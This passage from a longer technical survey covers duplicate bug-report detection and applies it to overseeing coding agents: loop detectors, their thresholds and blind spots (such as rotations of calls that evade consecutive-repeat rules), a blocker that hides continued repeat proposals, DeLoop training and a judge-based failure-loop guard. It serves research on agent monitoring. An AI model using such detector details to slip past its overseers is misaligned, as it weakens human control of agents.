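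Matching reports by ChatGPT's keywords instead of their full text can help or hurt. One Hadoop report consisted entirely of messages from a failed build. REP matched its full text to the wrong report, which had many of the same messages, while ChatGPT's keywords led to the right one. In a Spark report, ChatGPT left out the commands and output from a test. The earlier report it duplicated contained similar output, so REP could match the two from the full text but not from the keywords.

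### How the test data affect the results

Many earlier studies used old reports from one tracking system, Bugzilla. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by running REP, SABD and another neural network on different sets of reports.

| Possible bias | What they compared | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Reports from 2012–2014 and from 2018–2020 | 5 of 6 comparisons |
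| Later edits | Fields as first submitted and as they stood after editing | None of 6 |
| Choice of tracker | Bugzilla reports and those from Jira or GitHub | 5 of 6 comparisons |

Later edits to a report could have given the methods an unfair advantage, because a triager may correct the product or component after recognizing a duplicate. People had changed the component on about a quarter of the recent Mozilla reports. The test found no significant effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because some of the measured differences were medium or large.

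All the methods did worse on Mozilla's older reports, so old data do not always make a method look better. The tracker effect is less certain for REP than for the neural networks. When the researchers gave the methods equal amounts of training data from each tracker, REP's differences between trackers no longer met the strict significance threshold from the main test.

The number of earlier reports a program searches also affects its score. Wang and colleagues began their Firefox test with 744 earlier reports and added others one at a time, up to about 1,500. Zhang and colleagues searched a full year of reports, which for Mozilla meant tens of thousands. A recall rate of 93% in the smaller search therefore can't be compared with a rate of 60% in the larger one.

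Testing a method on ready-made pairs can overstate its performance even more. Two of the neural networks were originally tested on telling duplicate pairs from other pairs. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such tests greatly overestimate performance, because a new report has far more wrong candidates in real use. When they had these two networks rank a year of reports, both did worse than Bugzilla's built-in plain word search on all six projects.

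More recent ranking results are similar to CUPID's. *GitBugs* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) compared the titles of bug reports for the Cassandra database using a language model's embeddings, and achieved a recall rate at 10 of 61%. Most of the top ten suggestions had a similarity below 0.5, so a high cut-off would have discarded many of them. On current evidence, a triager who checks ten suggestions can expect to find the right bucket for roughly six in ten known duplicates, though the rate is much higher or lower for some projects. CUPID used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, so the same method might do better today.

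### Duplicates that share few words

In *Towards Understanding the Impacts of Textual Dissimilarity on Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, Jahan and Rahman (2022) measured how much harder it is to detect duplicate reports when they use different words. They studied 92,854 reports from Eclipse, Firefox and a group of mobile apps. They classed a duplicate pair as dissimilar if it fell in the lowest quarter for shared single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases, and as similar if it fell in the highest quarter for all three.

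For a standard method based on rare words, the recall rates at 10 were:

| Reports from | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Firefox | 39.9% | 26.6% |
| Mobile apps | 48.0% | 36.0% |

Jahan and Rahman report that 19% to 23% of duplicates are dissimilar, but this range mostly reflects their definition, which caps the share at 25%.

They also read 300 pairs to see why the wording differed. About 45% of the dissimilar group lacked instructions for reproducing the bug, compared with 13% of the similar group. Better report forms might therefore make some duplicates easier to find.

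Other pairs differ because the users saw different symptoms. In one pair from the mobile apps, one report describes a toolbar that disappears when it should stay in place, and the other describes text-selection markers in the wrong position, but both problems had the same cause. Zhang and colleagues found similar cases among the duplicates that the best methods missed, and suggest that a program would need to examine the code to connect them. For other missed pairs, the evidence was in a screenshot. One VS Code user described items that "overlap" and another described the program loading them twice, but their screenshots showed the same fault.

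### Suggesting a match and deciding automatically

A triager can ignore a bad suggestion, which makes a ranked list useful even when most of it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 new reports include 50 duplicates, and a program puts the right bucket first for 40% of the duplicates. A triager who checks the first suggestion for each report will find 20 duplicates and reject the other 980 suggestions. If the program accepted every first suggestion, it would sort those 20 correctly, put 30 duplicates in the wrong bucket and merge 950 new bugs with old ones.

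A program that decides automatically therefore has to leave most reports alone and act only on the clearest matches. Jalbert and Weimer built such a filter in 2008, and Tian, Sun and Lo describe it and try to improve it in *Improved Duplicate Bug Report Identification* (2012). The filter removes reports it classifies as duplicates before a triager sees them. The worst outcome is a hidden bug, where the filter removes every report of a bug that developers would otherwise have fixed. On reports from Mozilla, Jalbert and Weimer's filter hid no bugs but caught only 8% of duplicates.

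Tian and colleagues used REP to compare reports and added a measure of how far the closest match stands out:

relative similarity = similarity to the closest report ÷ average similarity to the next 19

For example, if the closest report scores 0.8 and the next 19 average 0.2, the ratio is 4. If the next 19 average 0.75, the ratio is about 1.1, which suggests that the new report is on a common topic and resembles many different bugs. This measure partly addresses the problem that one cut-off may not suit every report.

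Their filter caught 24.5% of duplicates, three times as many as the earlier one, but it hid 8.6% of the bugs. Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 200 are duplicates and 800 describe different bugs that developers would fix.

| Filter | Duplicates removed | Bugs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Jalbert and Weimer | 16 | 0 |
| Tian and colleagues | 49 | 69 |

The second filter hides more bugs than it removes duplicates. At these rates, the same would happen in any project where duplicates make up less than about 26% of reports. Patil and colleagues found duplicate shares between 2.0% and 28.2% in nine projects, and only two of the projects were above 26%.

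Tian and colleagues nevertheless count their filter as a 160% improvement, because they average the share of duplicates caught and the share of bugs left visible with equal weight. A triager can deal with a missed duplicate in a few minutes, but a hidden bug may never be fixed, so by that standard the filter that catches 8% of duplicates is better.

Like these filters, an overseer that stops an agent without asking anyone can tolerate few errors. It can tolerate many more if it instead shows the closest match to a person who has time to look.

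### Automatic decisions by language models

Newer systems often combine the two approaches. A lightweight program picks out a few likely matches, and a language model decides whether any of them is a duplicate, so the model doesn't have to check every earlier report.

In *TianoForge*, Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) tested ten language models this way on 75 reports about EDK II, a project that produces firmware, the software that starts a computer. For each report, a search found the five most similar reports, and the model decided whether any of them described the same root cause. The researchers told the models to answer "no" when in doubt.

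The 75 reports contained two real duplicate pairs, and each model found about one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o mini raised no false alarms. GPT-5.5 was right in 44% of the cases it flagged, and GPT-5.4 in 20%. Adding examples of past duplicates from the project's old tracker made most of the models less precise. With only two pairs to find, the test is weak evidence of which model is best, but it shows that telling models to be cautious doesn't prevent false merges.

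*PROBE* (2026) uses a similar system to match bugs that coding agents find against a reference list. Its first stage sends a pair to a language model if any of six similarity measures is high enough. One measure is whether the two descriptions refer to overlapping lines in the same file. On pairs not used to set the cut-offs, this stage kept 472 of 474 duplicates. The same filter would probably miss more duplicates among ordinary users' reports, which seldom identify a line of code. An agent's overseer, however, can usually see exactly which lines the agent changed.

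### Duplicates that nobody noticed

All these error rates depend on people having labeled the duplicates correctly. In Mozilla's guide for volunteers, *screening duplicate bugs*, the volunteer searches the tracker for words from the new report, tries another query or two if nothing turns up, and opens anything that looks like a match. If a match is "clear and certain", the volunteer adds a comment that names the original report.

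Bugzilla and Jira have fields for recording a duplicate, but on GitHub people often just write a comment. Zhang and colleagues collected these comments with a program that looked for phrases such as "Duplicate of" followed by a report number. They checked 384 of the resulting pairs from each of two projects and found 3 wrong for Kibana and 21 for VS Code. They did not look for duplicates that nobody had labeled.

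Such duplicates may be common. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took thousands of days to recognize some duplicates. The number of labeled duplicates also depends on how researchers collect the labels and from which years. In the data Zhang and colleagues used, 7% of VS Code reports were duplicates, while Patil and colleagues report 28.2%.

Missing labels affect both precision and recall. Suppose 1,000 reports include 100 duplicates, but people have labeled only 70 of them. A program flags 90 reports as duplicates: 56 labeled duplicates, 18 unlabeled duplicates and 16 reports of new bugs.

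| | Measured with the labels | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 56 of 90 (62%) | 74 of 90 (82%) |
| Recall | 56 of 70 (80%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Precision looks too low because the 18 unnoticed duplicates count as false merges. Recall looks too high because the program finds 80% of the labeled duplicates but only 60% of the others. That difference is an assumption, but it is plausible because volunteers find duplicates by searching for words, so they are more likely to miss pairs with different wording, which are also harder for programs to find. Some labels come from the programs themselves. In one VS Code case, a bot suggested a match, the person who wrote the report agreed, and the pair entered the test data.

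The EDK II tracker listed no duplicates among the 75 reports that Siavash and colleagues used, so at first any correct match would have counted as an error. They found the two real pairs by reading every report that a model had flagged. This corrected the precision figures, but a pair that all ten models missed would still have no label, so the true recall could be lower than the 50% they measured.

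## Catching exact repeats in an agent's run

An agent repeats itself exactly when it makes a call it has made before, with the same arguments, and gets the same observation back. A program can find these repeats by comparing text, without interpreting what the text means, and several agent systems already do this. Deciding what a match means for the run is harder.

### When a repeated state proves an endless loop

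A program's state is everything that affects its next step, and a deterministic program always does the same thing from the same state. If such a program receives no outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat everything it did since then and arrive there again, so it will never stop. For example, a program that should count to ten but never adds to its counter is in the same state after every pass through its loop. Jolt, a system from 2011, used this principle to detect infinite loops in running programs.

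The proof doesn't work for an agent. An agent's state includes the text that the model receives, and every call adds to that text. After running a command three times, the agent has three copies of the result in its history, so it hasn't returned to an earlier state. Many agents also choose actions partly at random, because the harness samples from the continuations to which the model assigns high probability. The environment may change too, as when a download finishes.

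An agent that repeats itself may stop without help. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, did some other work, and then ran the same search twice more. Each search returned the same coordinates because the agent had not marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run. In one small model's practice runs, they collected 9,403 cases where the agent repeated a call and later did something else.

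Choosing actions at random is of limited help in escaping a loop. *TIDE* (2026), a study of how agents improve during a run, found that models were usually more certain of their next action during loops than at other times, so sampling tends to produce the same action again. When Chen and colleagues made their agent's choices more random, the share of runs with a repeat rose slightly, from 57.3% to 63.3%.

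Since nobody can prove that a repeating agent is permanently stuck, developers usually cap the number of steps. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agent programs that lack an effective cap. Their tool reads a program's code and checks whether anything would force a cycle of model and tool calls to end. It reported 74 possible problems in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as the model's replies requested tools, so only the model could end the cycle. A cap would fix this, but it would also stop productive runs that reach the limit.

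### Rules that count identical calls

The rules in the next table check for repetition directly. The first three come from working agent systems, and Chen and colleagues use the last to measure repetition.

| Rule | What must match | Where it looks | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Tool, arguments, the agent's written thought, and observation | Events since the user's last message | Flags the agent as stuck at 4 matches, or at 3 if the action keeps causing errors |
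| OpenDev (Bui) | Tool and arguments | The last 20 calls | Warns the agent at 3 matches, then asks the user |
| Harness study | Tool and arguments, byte for byte | Consecutive calls only | Reminds the agent at 5, and ends the run at 8 if the calls fail identically |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool, arguments and observation | The whole run | Counts every repeat |

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, also flags an agent that alternates between two action-observation pairs for six cycles, sends three or more messages in a row without meaningful progress, or repeatedly exceeds the model's input limit. The detector is on by default and can halt the run.

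Including the thought in the comparison makes this rule stricter. If an agent writes "let me check again" before one test run and "I'll rerun the test" before the next, the two runs count as different actions, even if the commands and results are identical. Since models often reword their thoughts, the rule probably misses some exact repeats.

OpenDev instead computes a signature from each call's tool name and arguments, ignoring the thought and the result. When a signature appears for the third time in the last 20 calls, the harness refuses to run the call and warns the agent to try something else. If the agent makes the call again, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui explains that a model can't ignore a pause the way it can ignore a warning. (Bui's pseudocode leaves out the warning and pauses at once.) OpenDev added the rule because agents kept trying to read a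 file that didn't exist, and its older safeguards, such as the cap on steps, reacted too late.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that counts streaks of identical calls. Any different call ends the streak. The harness sends one reminder per streak, worded differently for calls that fail and calls that merely repeat. Calls that the harness refused for lack of permission don't count as failures. The detector was on in all 176 experimental settings, so the study didn't test whether it helped.

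An agent can accidentally evade a rule that counts only consecutive repeats, for example by listing a folder between test runs. OpenHands would catch that alternation after six cycles, but not a rotation of three different calls. OpenDev's window of 20 calls catches any rotation of up to nine calls, because the third appearance of a call then falls within the window. The drawback is that it ignores whatever the agent did between those repeats.

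### Cycles of states

*TIDE* looks for repetition in the environment's state instead of in single calls. A cycle is a stretch of a run that leaves a state and comes back to it, without any smaller cycle inside. An action that changes nothing is also a cycle. Going through a cycle once isn't a fault, since an agent that explores a dead end has to walk back. It becomes a loop only if the agent goes through the same states and actions again immediately afterward:

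loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles ÷ all actions

Suppose an agent in a maze walks into the same wall four times and then takes six useful steps. The first collision is a cycle and the next three repeat it, so 3 of the 10 steps are repeats and the loop ratio is 30%.

On a grid puzzle called FrozenLake, the ratio was 63.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both small models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was at most 0.2% in each of five environments, which included other puzzles, household tasks and a simulated shop. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones from the same family, although the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model looped slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter one on FrozenLake. These models are all well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the best agents loop now.

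The measure is conservative because it requires cycles to recur back to back. In the server example, Chen and colleagues' rule counts the second and third searches as repeats, while *TIDE*'s rule would count only the third because the agent did other work between the first two.

Whether states can be compared exactly also depends on how the environment presents them. The puzzles, household tasks and shop present their states as text, so *TIDE* compares that text exactly. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, it compares numerical representations of the screenshots and treats two states as the same if the similarity is at least 0.999. If the screenshots had to match exactly, a clock in the corner of the screen could make every state look new.

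### Repetition after the history is shortened

Chen and colleagues studied exact repeats mainly on CodeGym, which turns programming puzzles into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. They ignore differences in spacing or argument order when identifying repeats. They call a run looping if it contains at least one repeat.

The main agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks. With the full history in the model's input, 29.0% of runs looped. The share rose to 57.3% when the harness summarized older material after the history passed 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

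Summarizing happens only in longer runs, which have more chances to loop anyway, so the researchers also compared three Gemini models on only the tasks where summarizing had occurred. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped on 33.1% of these tasks with its full history and 61.9% with summaries. The other two Gemini models also looped more with summaries, but the increase was smaller. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs with or without summarizing.

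An experiment tested whether agents repeat calls because the record of those calls is no longer in their input. The researchers took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, all after the harness had summarized the history, and prepared two versions of the model's input for each. One included the agent's most recent call and its result, and the other left them out. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

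A short record worked almost as well as the full one. In a similar test at points where the agent had looped, deleting the record raised the repetition rate from 15.3% to 43.3%, while replacing it with a one-line summary of the call and its result raised the rate only to 17.6%. An overseer that can see the full log could therefore prevent many repeats by restoring a single line.

However, missing records explain only some of the repetition. Even with summarization, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the model's input. Listing the agent's past actions in the summaries also helped little, and between 52.0% and 62.7% of those runs looped.

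### Blocking repeats and training against them

The simplest response to an exact repeat is to refuse it. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the repeated call. They also trained the agent to avoid repeats with a method they call DeLoop.

| Qwen3-8B with summaries | Runs that proposed a call already made | Steps per run | Tasks solved |
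|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 69.8% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop training | 13.6% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
| Both | 13.7% | 4.84 | 27.7% |

With the blocker in place, only 5.7% of runs still contained a loop among the calls that the harness carried out. But the agent proposed repeats as often as before, and it used slightly more text per task because the model still had to write out each call. An overseer who looked only at completed calls would wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped repeating itself.

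Other interventions during the run did no better. Reminding the agent when a detector found it stuck left 58.7% of runs looping. This is consistent with the one-line record's success, because a reminder adds little if the model can already see the call and its result. Ending the run when the detector fired reduced the share of tasks solved from 25.1% to 21.7%. The drop is only about ten tasks, so chance may explain some of it, but it suggests some of the stopped agents would have recovered.

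DeLoop uses the agent's own recoveries as training examples. For each repeated call, a program finds the next action in the same run that was a different call and not a repeat. In the server example, it pairs the repeated search with the later call that marked the server as visited. Training then makes the later action more likely, relative to the repeated call, at the point where the repeat occurred. The program needs no correct answers or human labels, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

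This reduced the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1%. Training on randomly chosen pairs of actions from the agent's runs didn't reduce looping, which suggests that the label matters. In this environment, exact matching is accurate enough to train on, even though it uses only calls and observations.

Part of the improvement came from the agent giving up sooner, which left it fewer chances to repeat itself. When the researchers restarted the agent from 250 points where it had looped, the trained version submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the untrained version. But the trained agent also repeated itself less at the same stage of a run. At steps 5 to 9, for example, 4.1% of its actions were repeats, compared with 22.3% before training.

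### Whether loops cause failure

Looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six of the Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, by 59.5% to 33.4% on average. The two extremes look quite different:

| Model | Runs with a loop that failed | Runs without a loop that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

These figures don't show that the loops caused the failures. A hard task can make an agent fail and also keep it working longer, which gives it more chances to repeat a call.

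Two other results suggest that this is most of the explanation for the smallest model. The blocker prevented nearly all completed repeats, and training prevented nearly all proposed ones, yet neither changed the number of tasks solved much. With the full history, the odds of failure were 2.0 times as high in runs where the agent repeated a call and got a new result as in runs without such a call. For exact repeats, the odds were only 1.6 times as high. If wasted calls caused runs to fail, exact repeats should have had the stronger link to failure.

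Loops may, by contrast, keep larger models from solving tasks that they could otherwise solve. After DeLoop training, the share of tasks solved rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. However, the training also changed their behavior in other ways.

A loop is a useful warning sign for an overseer whether or not it causes the failure, but a single repeat is weak grounds for stopping an agent. More than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs succeeded, so ending every run at its first repeat would have stopped more successful runs than failed ones.

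### Exact matching on the six attempts

The parser example shows what these rules would do with a coding agent. Suppose the log of the six attempts contains eleven calls: five different edits and six identical commands to run all the project's tests. The test output is the same for attempts 1 to 4, changes to an ImportError in attempt 5, and changes again in attempt 6, when another test passes.

| Rule | Attempts it flags |
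|---|---|
| OpenHands | None |
| Harness study | None |
| OpenDev | 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Same call on unchanged files | 2 |

Neither OpenHands nor the harness study's rule detects a repeat, because the agent never runs the test more than twice in a row. OpenDev's rule triggers on the third run of the test command, at the end of attempt 3. It blocks that run, so the agent doesn't find out whether its edit worked. If the agent goes on to try its other ideas, the rule also flags every later test run, including the one that would show the partial repair in attempt 6.

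Chen and colleagues' rule flags attempt 4 because it ignores the edit before the test. Coding agents work by editing and retesting, so this false merge will keep happening. Attempt 3 does repeat attempt 1, but the rule flags it only because the output is the same, and would have flagged any other unsuccessful edit too.

The last row of the table is a proposed correction, in which the overseer computes a signature from the call and the contents of the project's files, and flags a call only if the whole signature has occurred before. The proof for ordinary programs then applies again. The agent isn't deterministic, but a test usually is, so running it again on the same files should give the same result. The overseer can therefore flag attempt 2 before the test runs. It can also recognize when an agent undoes an edit and retests the earlier code.

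The correction can still miss a repeat, because even a trivial edit, such as adding a blank line to a file, changes the signature. The signature also doesn't reflect anything stored outside the files, such as the contents of a database that the test reads.

Rules that compare observations have a similar weakness. Many test programs print how long they took, and a change from 0.03 to 0.04 seconds makes two otherwise identical outputs differ. A rule that requires identical observations would then miss even attempt 2. As with memory addresses in stack traces, the remedy is to remove such details before comparing. But no such cleaning would make attempt 5 match attempt 1, because the agent changed both the code and the error.

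### Repetition that is worth allowing

Some tasks require an agent to make the same call again. An agent that has started a ten-minute build might check on it every minute and read "running" nine times before it reads "finished". In a long list of search results, it may have to press "next page" repeatedly. The rules treat these cases differently:

| What the agent repeats | Same call? | Same observation? | Rules that count it |
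|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a job that is still running | Yes | Yes | All four in use |
| Pressing "next page" | Yes | No | OpenDev and the harness study |
| Reading the next 100 lines of a file | No | No | None |
| Rerunning an unreliable test | Yes | Often | All four, if the result is the same |

OpenHands would miss some of these if the agent worded its thoughts differently each time. Fan and colleagues explicitly say that reading a file from a new starting point ends a streak, which covers the third case. After the fifth check in the first case, their harness would remind the agent that it already had the result. It wouldn't end the run, because checking on a job isn't a failing call.

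A rule that compares only tools and arguments can't distinguish exact repeats from repeated calls that return something new. In Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, 24.9% of steps were exact repeats and another 10.6% repeated a call but got a different observation, so about three in ten repeated calls returned new information.

If a blocker answered a repeated call with the earlier result, an agent waiting on a build would keep reading "running" after the build had finished, which is worse than a false alarm. Training can also discourage useful repetition. After DeLoop training, repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps, although exact repeats fell much further, to 2.5%.

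One way to handle waiting is to give the agent a tool that returns only when the job has finished, so the agent calls it only once. Another is to exempt status checks from the rule, but with a time limit, because a job can hang. Hou and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to write inputs that keep an agent checking indefinitely.

Unreliable tests are a harder case because even an identical result can be informative. Suppose a test always fails when the code is wrong and fails 30% of the time when it is correct. After one failure, the agent estimates a 20% chance that the code is correct. A second failure lowers that chance to 7%, and a third lowers it to 2%. A fourth run would add almost nothing, so a limit of three identical results would suit this test. If the test instead failed 80% of the time on correct code, the same 20% estimate would fall only to 14% after the third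 failure, and the agent would have good reason to run the test again.

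## Matching attempts by the error they produce

An overseer can clean up an agent's error messages before comparing them, as crash-grouping programs do with stack traces. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) describes a program that does this for three widely used coding agents. The program is mainly meant to cut costs, but one of its three parts, the failure-loop guard, looks for agents that keep failing in the same way.

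### Computing a signature from error output

The guard's signature is the first error line of a failing output, with numbers, memory addresses and file paths removed. The overseer must first decide which outputs are failures. Searching for the word "error" would cause false alarms, because an agent might be reading a file that contains the word. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) identifies failed tool calls more carefully. Its program looks for an explicit failure flag, then applies rules written for known agents, and finally checks for standard error prefixes.

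The next table shows the result of applying the guard's signature to the six attempts, assuming that the test for three records reports first and that the wrapper in attempt 5 is called `safe_parse`. In the last column, a match is correct if the agent has tried nothing new since attempt 1.

| Attempt | First error line | Signature | Compared with attempt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guard around the parse call | AssertionError: 2 != 3 | `AssertionError: !=` | – |
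| 2. Rerun with no edit | AssertionError: 2 != 3 | `AssertionError: !=` | Match, correct |
| 3. Guard in the calling function | AssertionError: 2 != 3 | `AssertionError: !=` | Match, correct |
| 4. Wrong change to the tokenizer | AssertionError: 2 != 3 | `AssertionError: !=` | False merge |
| 5. Guard through a new wrapper | ImportError: cannot import name 'safe_parse' | `ImportError: cannot import name 'safe_parse'` | False split |
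| 6. Tokenizer repair for one line-ending style | AssertionError: 2 != 3 | `AssertionError: !=` | False merge |

Two of the four matches are right, and the signature finds two of the three repeats.

### Repeated errors in 60 coding tasks

Li and colleagues checked how often signatures recur. They ran Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8 once on each of 60 tasks from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects. The agent solved 50.

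| | Signature recurred | No signature recurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Run succeeded | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 60 |

A run's chance of failure is 10 in 60 (about 17%) before it starts and 9 in 45 (20%) after a signature recurs. Nine of the ten failed runs repeat a signature, but only because most runs do. Stopping every run at its first repeat would end four runs that would have succeeded for each one that would have failed.

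Stopping every run at its first repeat would have avoided 51% of all spending, but more than half of that money went to runs that later succeeded.

Ten failures are too few to establish much. If two of the nine failed runs with a repeat had not had one, the failure rate among runs with a repeat would have been 7 in 43, or 16%, instead of 20%, and the link would have disappeared. Even if repeats were unrelated to failure, there would be about a 22% chance of finding one in at least nine of the ten failed runs. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from about 10% to 35%, so a repeat could be useless as a warning or moderately useful. The data are much clearer about successful runs, of which probably 58% to 84% repeat a signature, at least for this agent and these kinds of tasks.

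Studies with larger samples also find weak links between repetition and failure, although they count different things. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, analyzed 2,500 coding runs, of which 27% failed. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Pattern | Successful runs with it | Failed runs with it | Chance of failure if it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
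| Same search twice within ten actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | 31% |
| Same file read three times within ten actions, with no edit to it in between | 34.0% | 44.7% | 33% |
| Ten or more searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34% |

Task difficulty may partly explain even these small increases. The long stretches of searching and reading appeared in 34.2% of runs on the easiest tasks and 67.6% of runs on the hardest.

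In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found visible signs of error about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), across 1,794 runs on command-line tasks. Agents reacted to at least one error signal in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the run became unrecoverable in only 37% of the failed ones. The people who labeled the runs could see how each one ended, which may have exaggerated this gap. Still, an overseer probably learns more from what an agent does after an error than from the error itself.

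### From a repeated error to an intervention

Since a repeated signature is weak evidence, Li and colleagues use it mainly to trigger a closer look. Their guard works in five steps:

1. It sets a turn budget from earlier successful runs in the same project. The budget is 1.25 times the 90th percentile of their lengths, so if 90% of them took 20 turns or fewer, the budget is 25 turns.
2. After each tool call, fixed rules check for repeated signatures, a high density of errors, or a run that has exceeded its budget. This step uses no language model.
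3. If a rule is triggered, a language model judges whether the agent is stuck. It reads counts of edits, errors and tests, along with the agent's last 24 actions. It sees the names of edited files but not their contents or the task description.
4. If the judge decides with at least 70% confidence that the agent is stuck, the guard restarts it with a short message. The message describes the repetition and suggests a different approach. The agent's edits remain in place.
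5. If the pattern returns and the judge again decides that the agent is stuck, the guard stops the run.

The judge is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as changing failures. When the judge lets the agent continue, the guard waits longer before calling the judge again.

The guard can also stop a run without the judge's agreement. The run must have reached 2.5 times its budget and meet three other conditions:

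- The agent has edited one file at least four times, or at least three different files.
- At least six outputs contain errors.
- At least 20% of failing outputs repeat an earlier signature.

The six attempts meet all three of these conditions if the parser, calling function and tokenizer are in separate files. Four of the six failing outputs repeat an earlier signature. The conditions are first met after attempt 6, when the agent has just found half of the correct repair. Only the turn budget would then prevent a forced stop.

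Run length is a better guide in some projects than in others. In the 60-task sample, failed runs on the plotting library Matplotlib averaged 45 turns, compared with 20 for successful ones. For the documentation tool Sphinx, the averages were 36 and 31. The failure averages come from only two Matplotlib runs and four Sphinx runs. Setting the budget also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. Li and colleagues took this from the benchmark's grader, but an ordinary project would need another measure of success.

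In one Sphinx task, the agent edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test, and the same failure recurred three times. The guard prompted it to reread what the test expected. The agent then read and ran the tests, and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 without the guard. In a task from the data library xarray, the guard stopped the agent after 25 turns. Without the guard, the agent also failed, after 32 turns.

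To measure the guard's effect separately from the rest of the system, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code three times on each of 277 SWE-Bench tasks:

| Model | Change in cost | Tasks solved without the guard | Tasks solved with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The costs include the judge's own calls. Each change in the success rate is about four tasks out of 277. Sonnet 5's gain is only slightly larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, so it could easily be chance. Opus 4.8's loss is more than twice that variation, although three repetitions are too few to be sure. The guard stopped about ten Opus 4.8 runs per repetition, so four mistaken stops among them would be enough to explain the drop.

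Lowering Opus 4.8's effort setting from high to medium was a simpler way to save money. It cut costs by 16.8%, and the model still solved 72.2% of tasks, nearly the same as with the guard. For Sonnet 5, the guard looks better, because medium effort reduced the success rate to 70.0%. Neither result shows how much matching errors helps on its own, since the guard also uses run length, edit counts and a judge.

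### Comparing errors while the code changes

Crash reports usually come from released versions of a program, which many people run unchanged. Different bugs tend to crash the program in different places, so two reports with the same key are fairly likely to share a cause. An agent, by contrast, edits the program between failures. If it faces the same failing test throughout, it will probably keep seeing the same message until the bug is fixed, whatever approach it tries.

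Suppose 30% of an agent's failed attempts repeat an earlier approach, and 90% of those return an old message. The value of a match then depends on how often a new approach also fails with an old message. These figures are invented:

| New approaches that fail with an old message | Chance of a repeated approach after a match |
|---|---|
| 5%, if different failures rarely look alike | 89% |
| 80%, if one test keeps failing | 33% |

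In the second case, a match raises the chance of a repeat only from 30% to 33%.

Different defects can produce test failures that look alike. In *230,439 Test Failures Later*, Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024) introduced small defects into 22 Java projects and recorded 149,909 test failures. They compared only the error type and stack trace of each failure and found 52,014 distinct signatures, an average of nearly three failures per signature. An agent's failures may look even more alike, because its edits usually target one bug rather than being spread across a program.

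Matching works better when the obstacle lies outside the code that is changing. *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching* (An, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to recognize failures from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, in the database system SAP HANA. Replacing numbers in error messages with a symbol and reducing stack traces to file and function names raised recall from 50% to 76%. Precision was about 96%, compared with 75% for calling every failure flaky. Many of these failures came from problems such as a refused database connection, which can recur with the same message while developers edit other parts of the system.

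Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that received "sudo: not found" from four commands in a row. The message meant that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed. The agent decided that it lacked permission and began working in the wrong folder. An overseer who compared the error messages would have noticed the repetition at the second command.

An unchanged obstacle can also make unrelated attempts look like repeats. In one series of tasks from the mathematics library SymPy, Li and colleagues found that all 57 runs that called the testing tool pytest failed with "No module named pytest". An agent that calls pytest there after two different edits will get the same error twice without having tested either edit. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) reports three SWE-Bench tasks in which all eight agents failed the testing phase for the same reason. The benchmark's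 maintainers confirmed that the benchmark was at fault, so one cannot infer anything about the agents' approaches from the matching failures.

The right response to a repeated error also depends on what the error means. Woo and colleagues distinguish errors that call for a retry, a correction or a stop. A web service that is temporarily unavailable may work on the next try. An edit that fails because a required field is empty needs different arguments. A request that fails because the agent lacks an access token can't succeed until someone supplies one. After a temporary error, five of the six models Woo and colleagues tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. A harness that warned agents about every repeated error might discourage these retries, which are already too rare.

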